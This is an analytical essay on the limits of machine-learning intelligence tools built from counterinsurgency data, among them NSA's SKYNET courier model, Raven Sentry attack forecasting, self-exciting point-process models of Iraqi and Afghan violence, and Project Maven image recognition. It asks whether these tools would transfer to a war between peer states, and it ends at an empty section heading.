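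Searches for companions produce false links in large populations. If two unrelated phones have a one in 100 chance of being at the same mast on any one trip, the chance of this happening on five trips in a row is one in ten billion. But 55 million phones form about 1.5 million billion pairs, so a search of all of them would find about 150,000 pairs that matched by chance, and shared bus routes would add many more.

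The other set, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), reports a machine-learning experiment that tried to find couriers from their behaviour alone, without following calls from known suspects. It covered about 55 million selectors, the agency's word for identifiers such as phone numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The team used 80 features of phone use and travel. It had seven examples known to belong to couriers, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. The team held out one pair at a time, trained the model on the other six, and tested whether it could tell the held-out pair from 100,000 random Pakistani selectors, which the team assumed belonged to innocent people.

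The simplest detector measured how close each selector was to the average courier. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees each trained on a random part of the data, performed better. The table gives the false-alarm rate at a threshold that misses half the couriers. Its last two columns count how many of the highest-scoring selectors in the full population were "tasked", meaning the agency was already monitoring them.

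| Detector | False alarms | Tasked, top 500 | Tasked, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers plus selectors from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18 percent would produce about 99,000 false positives among 55 million selectors. At 0.008 percent there would still be 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, an invented figure, the better model would find 500 of them among 4,900 alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be right. An analyst could find that list useful for choosing whom to investigate, but it would be a terrible list of people to bomb.

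The rates are also uncertain. If a detector catches four of seven couriers, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 18 to 90 percent. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 selectors means eight selectors. When the team added the extra training examples, a separate measure of how high the hidden couriers ranked got slightly worse, from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With so few couriers, neither change is strong evidence.

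The extra examples came from a search of the agency's reports for the word "courier". The team kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so these examples had already been selected for much the same behaviour that the model was supposed to discover. The count of tasked selectors has a similar weakness. The top 500 contained 21 of them, 33 times what chance would give, and the slides described this as a sign of being on the right track. The result does show that the model had learned something, but it measures agreement with earlier suspicions. If analysts had used travel rules to decide whom to monitor, they would agree with a model of travel even where both were wrong.

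Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made similar criticisms. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that there was too little training data, the data was unrepresentative, and the validation was inadequate.

One early result shows how distribution shift can degrade a detector. In the first experiments, the simple detector had an equal error rate of 10 to 20 percent, meaning that at some threshold it missed that share of couriers and falsely flagged the same share of everyone else. It did "much worse" when the team compared the couriers with selectors from Pakistan that had never left the region, although the couriers' behaviour had apparently not changed. The random forest, a better model trained on 100,000 new examples from this comparison group, then recovered much of the lost accuracy. A staff in the first week of a war would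 have trouble finding such new examples.

Among selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest score went to one that, according to the slides, probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, according to Dawn's *Al Jazeera's Islamabad journalist put on US watch list* (2015). The Intercept (2015) noted that he had spent his career reporting on the Taliban and al-Qaeda and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The model was meant to find people who travel like couriers, and a reporter who visits militant leaders does travel like one. The score could therefore be accurate about his movements without being evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

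Defenders also point out that the slides label the results preliminary. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, thought, and hoped, that the algorithm probably only advised analysts, who made the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it more likely that metadata was one of several inputs to human decisions, but stresses that outsiders cannot know without more openness. The slides therefore do not prove that SKYNET chose people for drone strikes. They are good evidence that the model had little validation in 2012, but the agency may have later improved it or dropped it.

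### When the baseline breaks

War against a peer would change the ordinary activity that the model takes as normal. Suppose a compound has an average of four vehicle movements a day, which follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events at a steady rate. An alarm at ten or more movements sounds with probability

P(*X* ≥ 10) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / *k*!, summed from *k* = 0 to 9.

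With λ = 4 this is 0.8 percent, or about three false alarms a year. When war comes, refugees pass through, relatives move in and the neighbours fetch water by truck, so the mean triples to 12. The alarm now sounds on about 76 percent of days, though the threat has not changed. For a staff watching 100 such compounds, alarms rise from about one a day to 76. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 38 hours of work a day.

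The obvious fix is to raise the threshold, but then a hostile unit could go undetected. In the table, a hostile unit that uses the compound adds an average of eight movements a day.

| Situation | Alarm at | Ordinary days with an alarm | Days with an alarm when the unit is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war, mean 4 | 10 | 0.8% | 76% |
| War traffic, mean 12 | 10 | 76% | 99.5% |
| War traffic, threshold reset | 22 | 0.6% | 36% |
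| Residents have fled, mean 1 | 10 | practically none | 41% |
| Residents have fled, threshold reset | 5 | 0.4% | 95% |

With the old threshold, a harmless tripling of traffic looks exactly like the arrival of the unit, since both raise the mean from 4 to 12. Resetting the threshold removes the false alarms but halves the chance of noticing the unit on a given day, because its eight movements are now hidden in heavier traffic. In an empty town, the old threshold misses the unit more often than not, while a reset threshold works better than it did before the war. This kind of model can therefore still work in wartime if someone knows the new mean.

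Learning the new mean takes time. The standard error of an average over *n* days is √(λ/*n*), so for a mean of 12 movements a day it is 2.4 after two days and falls to 0.6 after 30. If a command post moves every 24 hours, the analyst gets at most one day of data at each location. Contested airspace makes this worse by reducing the number of observations.

Military vehicles also travel in convoys, which violates the assumption that events are independent. If an average of one convoy of four vehicles passes each day, the mean is still four vehicles, but ten or more appear on any day with at least three convoys, or about 8 percent of days. That false-alarm rate is ten times as high as it would be if vehicles arrived independently with the same average. A threshold learned from private cars would be wrong for a supply road even with a perfect estimate of the mean.

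### Individuals and units

The archive has a deeper mismatch with a peer enemy because its models describe individuals. In counterinsurgency, it matters whether a particular man is a courier, and his behaviour is often the only clue. In a regular army, orders fix most of a soldier's day, so thousands of drivers have much the same routine, and any driver who dies is replaced. Individual behaviour also matters much less legally in a war between states. A Just Security article raised the concern that metadata about a person's associations could replace evidence of what he had done, but a soldier in a state's army is generally a lawful target because he belongs to it.

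Analysts identify regular units by equipment, organisation and doctrine. An air-defence battery needs a radar, launchers, a command vehicle and trucks with spare missiles, and its manuals give a sensible distance between them. An analyst who finds two launchers and a radar can therefore predict roughly where the rest should be, even without having watched that battery before. American analysts became good at this during the Cold War and could anticipate some Soviet bomber and missile activity because it followed doctrine. A model that starts from a template of a unit's usual equipment and layout needs much less observation of each unit, but it will go wrong if the template is wrong or if the enemy disperses its vehicles, mixes equipment from shattered units or puts out decoys.

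The links between people also differ in a war between peers. A staff has to discover an insurgent network one contact at a time, but it largely knows an enemy brigade's chain of command before the war. It then needs to find out where the brigade is.

SKYNET also depended on records from phone companies in a country that was not at war with the United States. A peer government controls its own networks, can shut them down near the front, and gives its troops encrypted radios and buried cables. Its commanders can also order troops to stop transmitting. A model that treats low phone use as suspicious would then flag a whole division, or detect nothing because no phones were on.

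Interception remains a main source of intelligence in large-scale combat, however. Encryption hides the content of a radio message but not the transmission, and an active radar has to emit a signal that may reveal its type. The software needs to recognise transmitters and locate them, and records of who phoned whom in Waziristan are of little use in training it to do that.

### Routines of regular forces, and when they end

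Supporters of pattern-of-life analysis reasonably reply that regular forces also have routines, often stricter than those of insurgents. Ships return to the same piers, depots receive fuel and ammunition by road and rail, garrisons train on a calendar, and aircraft go in for maintenance after a set number of flight hours. States have watched each other's bases and ports for decades, so their peacetime baselines may cover far longer periods than any collected in a Helmand village. Satellites are also well suited to watching fixed sites.

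Advocates of activity-based intelligence add that the method works without a camera over every road, because an analyst can combine a satellite picture from Monday with a signal intercepted on Tuesday and a rail timetable. Syria is a partial example. After the chemical attack near Damascus on August 21, 2013, the White House said that in the preceding three days the United States had collected human, signals and imagery intelligence on activities it associated with preparations for the attack. A regular force had left traces in several kinds of data before it acted. But there was no public warning before the attack, which suggests that the traces were easier to collect than to put together in time.

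The approach is most useful before a war and while it is starting, because the peacetime baseline is still valid and changes stand out against it. If fuel wagons arrive at a depot that normally gets one train a week, or field hospitals appear beside a training ground, the departure from routine is a warning.

A patient enemy can shift the baseline gradually. Suppose a base normally holds 40 vehicles, with random day-to-day variation of about five, and software sounds an alarm when the count is 15 above the average of the past 30 days. If the enemy adds five vehicles a month, the average lags by about two weeks, and the count stays only two or three vehicles above it. After a year the base holds 100 vehicles, and the alarm has sounded perhaps twice, by chance. Comparing each count with a fixed average from years ago would expose the build-up, but it would also cause false alarms whenever a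 base grows for harmless reasons. Repeated exercises have a similar effect on people. Egypt held many of them along the Suez Canal before it attacked in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise.

Years of data on peacetime routines become much less useful for finding units once they leave their barracks. An analyst can see from an empty garrison that a brigade has gone but not where, and the brigade's new position in a forest has no history to compare it with. Units could leave days before the first shot or within hours of it, depending on how much warning the enemy gives its own troops.

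Knowledge of fixed supply routes stays useful for much longer. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies bombed bridges, rail centres and repair shops to slow German reinforcements, a campaign that Bechtel cites as a model for targeting in large-scale combat. Nearly five years into the Second World War, it was still very useful to know where the railways ran. Traffic figures go out of date sooner, because trains take other lines once a bridge is down and an army that expects more attacks splits its large depots into small ones. If the front settles for some months, analysts can start to build a wartime baseline, provided their sensors can reach the area often enough and the enemy does not change its routes every few days.

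## Forecasting attacks from incident records

An attack forecaster uses a list of past attacks to estimate where and when the next ones will come. It does not need to track any particular person or vehicle. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan produced unusually long and detailed lists because American and allied units reported incidents in much the same way for years.

### What counted as an event

The military called its incident reports significant activity reports, or SIGACTs. The best-known public collection is the Afghan War Diary, about 77,000 secret reports from 2004 to 2009 that WikiLeaks published in 2010. They range from stop-and-search operations to full battles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer analysis predicted rises, ebbs in Afghanistan violence* (2012). A raw count therefore mixes insurgent and NATO actions, and a rise may only mean more patrols. *Bootstrap Methods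 for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) separates the two by sorting the reports by which side started the event.

Many researchers studying Iraq used data from Iraq Body Count, an organisation that records civilian deaths when at least two reliable news sources confirm them. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Models of Civilian Deaths in Iraq*, Lewis, Mohler and colleagues used 15,977 of its entries, from March 2003 to December 2007. They counted a car bomb that killed fourteen people in Baghdad and a shooting that killed one person as one event each. The data would not include a bomb that killed only soldiers, or nobody.

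Troops filed the SIGACTs, so the reports covered most attacks on NATO forces but often missed violence in places without Western troops. Reporting by the Afghan army and police was inconsistent until at least 2012. Suppose a district has 100 attacks a month and patrols learn of 60 of them. If half the patrols leave and the rest learn of only 30, a forecaster working from the reports would conclude that violence had halved, even though the number of attacks had not changed.

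Incidents would be hard to define in a peer war. An artillery battery can fire hundreds of shells in a day, and no staff will write a report on each. Units under fire with jammed radios may report late, and a destroyed headquarters can't report at all, so the records could be least complete where the fighting is heaviest.

### Raven Sentry

By 2019 the United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan. Surveillance aircraft were moving to other regions, the informant network was shrinking, and fewer analysts remained to warn Afghan forces of attacks. A small team of intelligence officers began building a forecasting system in October 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry*. Colonel Thomas Spahr, then chief of staff of the intelligence branch at NATO's headquarters in Kabul, took part in the project and describes it in *Raven Sentry*. The system's only task was to predict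 attacks on provincial and district centres.

The analysts began by studying what had preceded past attacks. One of them had earlier built templates of typical attacks with Lester Grau of the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. The team then trained the model on three unclassified databases of past attacks. An attack reported in the press was probably large enough to have left traces elsewhere, so analysts searched satellite images and social media from the several weeks before it for activity at mosques, religious schools, meeting places and known infiltration routes. They labelled much of this by hand in spreadsheets, using one-kilometre grid squares.

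Engineers from a commercial firm set the trained model to monitor 17 commercial sources of geospatial data, along with news reports and map data. Unusual activity raised a district's risk score, as could a political gathering that might attract an attack or residents who seemed to expect one. Background conditions that were not direct signs of an attack also moved the score up or down. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4 Celsius), it was not raining and less than 30 percent of the moon was lit. The score usually crossed the warning threshold only after several anomalies, often combined with these background conditions. Analysts turned the warnings into weekly reports and checked them against other intelligence. One report gave July 1 to 12 as the likely window for an attack on Jalalabad.

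The moon is less than 30 percent lit on about 11 nights of each lunar month. Even if every attack had fallen on one of those nights, the risk on those nights would have been only 2.7 times the average, so the system needed the other signs as well as moonlight.

The team also tried to use the military's classified incident database but gave up because moving the data to an unclassified network took too long. It therefore trained the war's best-known attack forecaster mainly on attacks reported in the news.

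The model could forecast attacks because they repeated earlier patterns. Some hit exactly the same places as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s, at the same time of year, with similar groups of fighters and identical weapons. The mountains and roads were the same, and fighting still followed the seasons. The model also drew on local habits, such as shopkeepers closing a market early when they had heard that an attack was coming.

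Little of this would carry over to a war with China or Russia. Early market closings could not warn of an attack where residents had already fled. Dark nights would matter less to troops with thermal sights, and infiltration routes would not help predict missile strikes. Analysts have no forty-year record of Chinese landings on Taiwan from which to draw a template. A staff could use the same method to list indicators of a regular army's offensive, but it would have very few past offensives to test the list against.

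### What 70 percent accuracy could mean

In October 2020 the analysts judged that the system was about 70 percent accurate, and it began to run full-time. Spahr does not define accuracy, and the meaning of the figure depends heavily on the definition. Suppose a staff makes weekly forecasts for 200 towns over ten weeks, or 2,000 forecasts, and an attack occurs in the town and week covered by 40 of those forecasts. The table shows three systems that could each be described as 70 percent accurate. The top row is based on a false alarm in one of every ten forecasts for a week without an attack.

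| What the 70 percent refers to | Attacks with a warning | False alarms | Warnings that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that had a warning | 28 of 40 | 196 | 12.5% |
| Warnings followed by an attack | 7 of 40 | 3 | 70% |
| All forecasts that were right | 28 of 40 | 588 | 4.5% |

A system that never gave a warning would be right in 98 percent of its forecasts and would be useless.

Spahr gives no false-alarm rate either. He writes that the team tuned the model like a cancer screening, accepting some false positives to miss fewer attacks. In testing, the model responded to more than 41 past attacks in five violent provinces, usually with over 48 hours' warning. This is encouraging, but he does not say how many attacks the model missed, how often it gave a warning in a quiet week, or whether it had been trained on those same attacks. The team also looked for indicators by working back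 from attacks, so its data, like the files from raids, may have held few harmless cases for comparison.

False alarms can be defensible. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which forecasts where conflict will occur, produced more false positives when violence fell in northeastern Nigeria after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The long-term danger remained, so resources sent there might not have been wasted. Acting on a warning from Raven Sentry also took little effort if it only meant pointing a satellite somewhere else. But if every false alarm counts as a real risk that did not materialise, no result can show that a forecaster is wrong. A fairer test is to take all the weeks to which the system gave, say, a 20 percent risk and check whether about a fifth of them brought an attack.

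The system should also beat a simple rule. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a competition to forecast deaths in armed conflict, gave its entrants several such rules as benchmarks. The strongest one for whole countries used the death counts from the past twelve months as its forecast. Spahr reports no such comparison, so it is unclear whether Raven Sentry did better than a list of the towns that insurgents had attacked most often the year before. Specialists still debate how to score forecasts for small areas, as *The geometry of conflict* (2026) acknowledges, partly because reports often give the wrong location for an event.

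### Predicting 2010 from the Afghan War Diary

*Point process modelling of the Afghan War Diary* (Zammit-Mangion, Dewar and colleagues, 2012) reports a better-documented academic test. The researchers treated each incident as a point in space and time and estimated how the intensity of violence changed across the country. They fitted the model to reports from 2004 to 2009, forecast violence in 2010, and checked the forecast against separate incident counts from the Afghanistan NGO Safety Office.

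In Baghlan province, incidents rose from 100 in 2009 to 222 in 2010, close to the model's median forecast of 228, according to Mother Jones' *Afghan War Games* (2012). Forecasts and outcomes also correlated well across 32 provinces. Guido Sanguinetti, a co-author of the study, said the model used no information about military plans or political initiatives. This makes the result more impressive, because the American troop surge also took place in 2010. He told Science News that the model's uncertainty estimates were useful too, because a commander might act differently where the outlook was unclear.

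However, a high correlation does not show that the predicted counts were accurate. If the count in every province had exactly doubled, a forecast that copied the 2009 figures would have correlated perfectly with the outcome but been too low by half. Baghlan is a harder test, because copying the old figure would have failed there, but it is only one province. According to *Sparse Approximate Inference for Spatio-Temporal Point Process Models* (2013), the model also worked at a scale of about 100 kilometres, which is too large to show fighting move or spread locally, even though conflict can develop over distances of about 10 kilometres. It could help a headquarters decide which provinces needed more hospitals, but it was not detailed enough to help a convoy choose a road.

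The forecast succeeded without knowledge of the attackers' plans because incidents in Afghanistan were numerous and mostly small. When hundreds of local groups each decide whether to plant a bomb, their decisions largely average out, so the total number of attacks changes fairly smoothly.

### Self-exciting models

Attacks tend to come in clusters. An insurgent cell that succeeds on one road may try it again the next week, and a killing may provoke a reprisal. Statisticians describe this with a self-exciting model, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks, and others have applied them to infectious disease and crime, as Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, explains. In its common form, the expected number of events per day at time *t* is

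λ(*t*) = *m* + *n* · Σ *w* e^(−*w*(*t* − *tᵢ*)), summed over all past events *tᵢ*.

Here *m* is the base rate of events that no earlier event triggered, *n* is the average number of events each event triggers directly, and 1/*w* is the average delay before those triggered events occur.

Each base event triggers an average of *n* others, which trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the total is 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*), so a base rate of *m* gives a long-run average rate of *m*/(1 − *n*). A district with a base rate of 0.2 events a day would average 6 events in 30 days with no triggering, 12 with *n* = 0.5, 60 with *n* = 0.9, and 120 with *n* = 0.95. When *n* is high, a small error in estimating it can double the forecast.

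Lewis and colleagues (2012) fitted models of this type to data from the Karkh district of Baghdad and the Iraqi cities of Najaf, Mosul and Fallujah. They tried a constant base rate and three that could change over time. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. The last two columns of the table show how much the score improves when a model includes triggering.

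| Area | Events | *n* with a constant base rate | Triggered share in the best model | AIC gain, constant base rate | AIC gain, smoothed base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karkh | 2,278 | 0.96 | 36% | 2,425 | 25 |
| Najaf | 149 | 0.59 | 37% | 65 | 46 |
| Mosul | 1,300 | 1.00 | 49% | 800 | 7 |
| Fallujah | 501 | 0.88 | 40% | 325 | 16 |

They concluded that triggering caused 37 to 50 percent of the violence. The table supports some triggering in all four places, but the estimates depend heavily on whether the base rate is held constant. With a constant base rate, 94 percent of the events in Karkh appeared to be triggered by earlier ones. That share fell to 36 percent when the base rate could follow the general rise in violence. In Mosul, the same change removed most of the evidence for triggering.

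The paper also states that in three of the areas each event led to slightly more than one other, which, taken literally, would make violence grow without limit. But the smoothed model multiplies the triggering term by a weight, about 0.36 in Karkh, so the effective *n* there is about 0.36.

Later work addressed the same difficulty of separating real contagion from events that cluster for some other reason. *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (Mohler, 2013) did so by letting the base rate vary randomly. *Modeling and Estimation for Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Models of Terrorist Activity* (2017) showed that whether a model found triggering in Iraqi data depended on how it represented the spread of violence. The distinction matters to a commander because a quick response to one attack may prevent several more if attacks trigger each other, but not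 if they all come from a general worsening of conditions.

The smoothed model is also limited as a forecaster because it estimates each day's base rate from events both before and after that day. This suits a study of the past, but a forecaster doesn't have the later events. *Modeling Terror Attacks with Self-Exciting Point Processes* adapts the model and tests it more strictly, training on attacks from 1970 to 2017 and forecasting those of 2018. This tests whether the model stays accurate over time, though only for terrorism.

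### The sizes of attacks

Incident records also show how deadly attacks were. In 2009 Juan Camilo Bohorquez and colleagues reported in *Nature* that attacks in nine insurgencies, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan, followed roughly the same power law. The chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−(α−1), with α close to 2.5. Under this law, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 32 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10.

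If the power-law exponent α is exactly 2.5, the deadliest 1 percent of attacks cause about 22 percent of the deaths, and if it is 2.2, they cause 46 percent. Averages over past attacks therefore predict the next one poorly, because a single bombing can kill more people than months of small attacks. To illustrate Raven Sentry's reports, Spahr gives a forecast of 41 deaths with a 95 percent confidence interval of 27 to 55. An interval this narrow and symmetrical would suit a bell curve, but if deaths follow a power law, it would understate the risk of a much deadlier attack.

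Dobias and Wanliss (2012), in *Fractal Properties of Conflict in Afghanistan Revisited*, broadly confirmed the earlier findings with a much larger set of Afghan data. But they found that daily incident counts followed a power law only above a certain value, so the law describes days with many incidents better than ordinary days.

Bohorquez and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which insurgent groups keep merging and splitting, and larger groups carry out deadlier attacks. This explanation would not apply to a regular army, which forms brigades of a set size and combines them on orders, even if the sizes of its battles followed a similar curve. Comparing the two kinds of war is difficult because research on wars between states has mostly counted the dead in whole wars, as the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson did in the 1940s. He too found many small cases and a few enormous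 ones, but a war is a different unit from an ambush, and a battle that lasts four months along a 60-kilometre front is hard to compare with either.

### When one headquarters plans the attacks

A self-exciting model assumes that recent violence makes further violence likelier and that quiet makes it less likely. An army preparing an offensive often does the opposite, because it pauses to move troops and stockpile ammunition. Take a sector with *m* = 0.2, *n* = 0.9 and an average delay of 10 days. It has two attacks a day on average. If the enemy stops attacking for 30 days to prepare, the model's rate falls to

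0.2 + 1.8 · e^(−3) ≈ 0.29 a day,

a drop of 85 percent, on the eve of the largest attack of the year.

The opening night of such an offensive might bring 500 missile strikes, all from one decision. A model that treats them as separate events would represent them as a chain reaction and forecast many more strikes. But if the enemy had fired most of its missiles, the next night would be quiet. An analyst could count the whole salvo as one event, but would then have perhaps five events in a war, too few to estimate *m* or *n*.

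When operations are planned together, one can also make another less likely, because a corps that attacks in the north has fewer reserves for an attack in the south. The usual self-exciting model cannot represent this, because an event in that model can only raise the rate of later events. More flexible versions allow events to lower the rate, but they have more parameters to estimate from the same few operations.

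*Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011) forecast the intervals between days with fatal attacks, province by province, and even its worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. Insurgents who knew of the forecasts could have changed their timing, but according to the paper their freedom to do so was limited because they depended on passing convoys, available explosives and local sympathy. Yet in each Iraqi province the trend eventually stopped, and the intervals generally grew longer after that. A state with its own arms factories has more freedom than insurgents to choose when to attack, at least while its stocks last.

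Insurgents can be more unified than the usual contrast with a centrally controlled army suggests. The economists Trebbi and Weese analysed daily Afghan incidents from 2004 to 2009 and concluded that the Taliban were a highly unified group. But a unified movement can still let local commanders decide where and when to attack. The forecasts work because many such decisions are partly independent, and some decisions in a peer war would be too. Partisan attacks behind the front, or daily exchanges of fire along a stable line, might produce a record much like Iraq's. Forecasters could reasonably start with these cases, using a self-exciting model with newly estimated parameters.

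Models of this kind are weakest at predicting sudden escalations, which matter most in a war between states. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* points out that a forecast of zero deaths everywhere could not have predicted the escalation in Ukraine in 2022. A forecast that copies the past twelve months would do little better in any country that has just had a quiet year.

### How far findings from the two wars extend

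Political scientists have used the same incident records to study why violence rose and fell, and some of their findings could help a forecaster choose inputs. In *Small Wars, Big Data* (2018), Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro argue that information from residents matters most. They found that in Basra in 2006 each additional tip was associated with a 50 percent reduction in mortar attacks and a 15 percent reduction in roadside bombs. In *Lessons From the Long War* (2019), a favourable review of the book, the Special Forces officer Griffiths warns that it draws overwhelmingly on Iraq and Afghanistan and that most civil wars involve no Western intervention.

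A team at the University of Maryland read more than 400 works on counterinsurgency from 2002 to 2022. Radziszewski reports in *The Lessons of 20 Years of Counterinsurgency Research* that just over 20 percent of them tested particular strategies across several countries in more than one region. She doubts that practices drawn from single cases will give similar results elsewhere.

Findings that hold in both Iraq and Afghanistan deserve more confidence. Iraq is mostly flat, urban and literate, and its war had a strong sectarian element. Afghanistan is mountainous and rural, with low literacy and an opium trade that helped fund the insurgency. A pattern that appears in both probably does not depend on any of these conditions.

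But the two wars had the same imbalance of power. American forces could strike almost anywhere insurgents operated, at any hour, so a single phone tip could be enough to destroy a cell. Insurgents had to worry more about neighbours informing on them than about finding recruits. Findings that depend on this imbalance may well apply to other lopsided wars, such as Britain's in Malaya or the Colombian government's against its rebels. They may not apply even to a civil war in which the government lacks aircraft and good intelligence.

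A peer war lacks this imbalance. Residents could still report a column of tanks, and the report might be valuable, but it would no longer reliably lead to a strike, because the column would have air defences and artillery support and might be gone within the hour. A model trained on data from Basra to estimate how much each tip reduces the next week's attacks would be relying on a relationship that depended on who controlled the air.

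## Recognising military objects in imagery

A tank has much the same outline in every war, so models that recognise objects in images should carry over to a new war better than models that forecast attacks or learn routines. Project Maven is the best-known test of that idea. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved it in April 2017 with China in mind, believing that China had spent ten years studying American weaknesses. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of the 2026 book *Project Maven*, told The Wire China that the team began with places like Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American drones were flying there and supplied the video.

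### Maven's first pictures and labels

Allen (2017) explains in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists why the Pentagon chose to start with video from the small ScanEagle drone and the larger Gray Eagle and Reaper. AI experts had advised it to begin with a narrow problem that had plenty of data, put no lives at stake and could tolerate occasional failures. Much of the analysts' work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet, and software could take over the counting.

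In a Modern War Institute essay, Richard Shultz and General Clarke cite estimates of 327,000 hours of drone video for 2011 and about 700,000 hours for US Central Command in 2017. But according to Manson, the team could not get several years of stored footage to work with current systems. Engineers instead posted hard drives to units in the field and asked them to copy their richest data. The drives went to Special Operations Command in Tampa, where staff selected and labelled the material. Fifty or more drives were in transit at any time.

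The first Maven models therefore probably learned little from the years of heaviest fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the twenty-year archive contributed less to them than its size suggests. The newer footage, however, showed the same kind of war.

Allen reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 150,000 frames in 83 minutes. The labelled images presumably came from many flights, so they were far more varied than 83 continuous minutes of video, but they were still a tiny part of what the drones had recorded.

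The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Manson says they were inconsistent, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Labelling still causes problems, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. A model trained on bad labels learns the mistakes, and bad labels in the test set make correct answers count as wrong, so a flawless model would score 90 percent if one test label in ten were wrong.

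The early software drew boxes around vehicles, buildings and people and showed them on a map. Shultz and Clarke put its accuracy at around 50 percent and say it was poor at telling men, women and children apart. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections were wrong. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, but later found some use for it with help from a Maven contractor. During one American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the screens had noticed.

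Around 2020 the project also began training models on satellite photographs, which can cover defended areas but show less detail. A tank hull 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 2,450 pixels in a drone image at 10 centimetres per pixel, but only about 270 in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. A vehicle's movement often makes it stand out in video, but a single photograph doesn't show movement.

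According to CSIS, the NGA took over production of the recognition models in 2022. Maven Smart System, a separate software platform built by Palantir, displays the models' detections alongside other data. At Central Command, the platform drew on 179 sources in 2024, so the platform's speed and popularity are weak evidence of how often the recognition models are right.

### From cars to launchers

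A detector draws boxes around parts of an image and gives each box a score *z* for every category in its list. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(category *k*) = e^(*z_k*) / Σ e^(*z_j*), summed over all categories *j*.

One category is "background", meaning nothing of interest. The probabilities across the categories always add up to 1, so a model with no category for missile launchers must assign a launcher to one of its existing categories.

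Suppose a detector with four categories gives a truck-mounted radar scores of 2.0 for vehicle, 1.0 for building, −1.0 for person and 1.5 for background. These scores convert to probabilities of 49, 18, 2 and 30 percent. If the software shows only boxes above 50 percent, the radar does not appear. From a slightly different angle, the vehicle score might rise to 2.5 and its probability to 62 percent, so a box marked "vehicle" would appear. The box would flicker on and off as the drone circled, and an analyst would never learn that the vehicle was a radar.

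Missing labels can also harm training. If labellers box the cars in a frame but skip a radar standing next to them, the usual training procedure treats the radar as background and lowers the model's scores for every other class at that spot. The model then learns to ignore radars. Developers run this risk whenever they reuse old footage for a new purpose without relabelling it.

The table sets out how four kinds of military equipment would fare with a detector that has only the early categories.

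| Object | Likely output | Why that is not enough | What developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Vehicle | It looks no different on the map from a family car | Labelled tanks of several types, from many angles |
| Mobile missile launcher | Vehicle | With its launcher lowered it resembles a heavy lorry | Pictures of it both driving and ready to fire |
| Air-defence radar | Vehicle, building or background | Its shape changes when the crew folds the antenna | Both shapes, and preferably a record of its signals |
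| Warship | Background or building | Early footage came mostly from over land | Ship imagery in different seas and weather |

New labels would solve much of this, since a tank is not hard to recognise in a clear picture. Concealment is a harder problem. Drones usually filmed insurgents in plain view, but regular armies park under trees and spread nets over their vehicles. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, without a published test, but it comes from a front between two regular armies.

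Camouflage can distort a model's test results as well as its detections, because labellers miss hidden vehicles too. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles, the labellers find 70, and the model finds 63 of those. Its measured detection rate is 90 percent, but if it found none of the other 30 vehicles, its true rate is 63 percent. Any of those 30 that it did find would be wrongly counted as false alarms.

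Decoys cause the opposite error, false detections. If an enemy puts out one convincing dummy for each real launcher, half of the launchers a model detects will be dummies, even if it recognises the shape of a launcher perfectly. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had few launchers worth imitating, so footage from there would give a model few examples from which to learn the small signs of a dummy, such as missing tyre tracks or a hull that stays cold.

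In Ukraine the algorithms also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, according to Manson, so they were no help in judging whether an attack had worked. If a brigade loses 40 of its 100 tanks and leaves the wrecks in the field, such a model still counts 100. A commander using that count would overestimate the brigade's strength and might fire scarce missiles at wrecks. In counterinsurgency, staffs rarely needed to know how many vehicles the enemy had left, so labellers had little reason to categorise burnt-out cars separately.

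### When both sides drive the same vehicle

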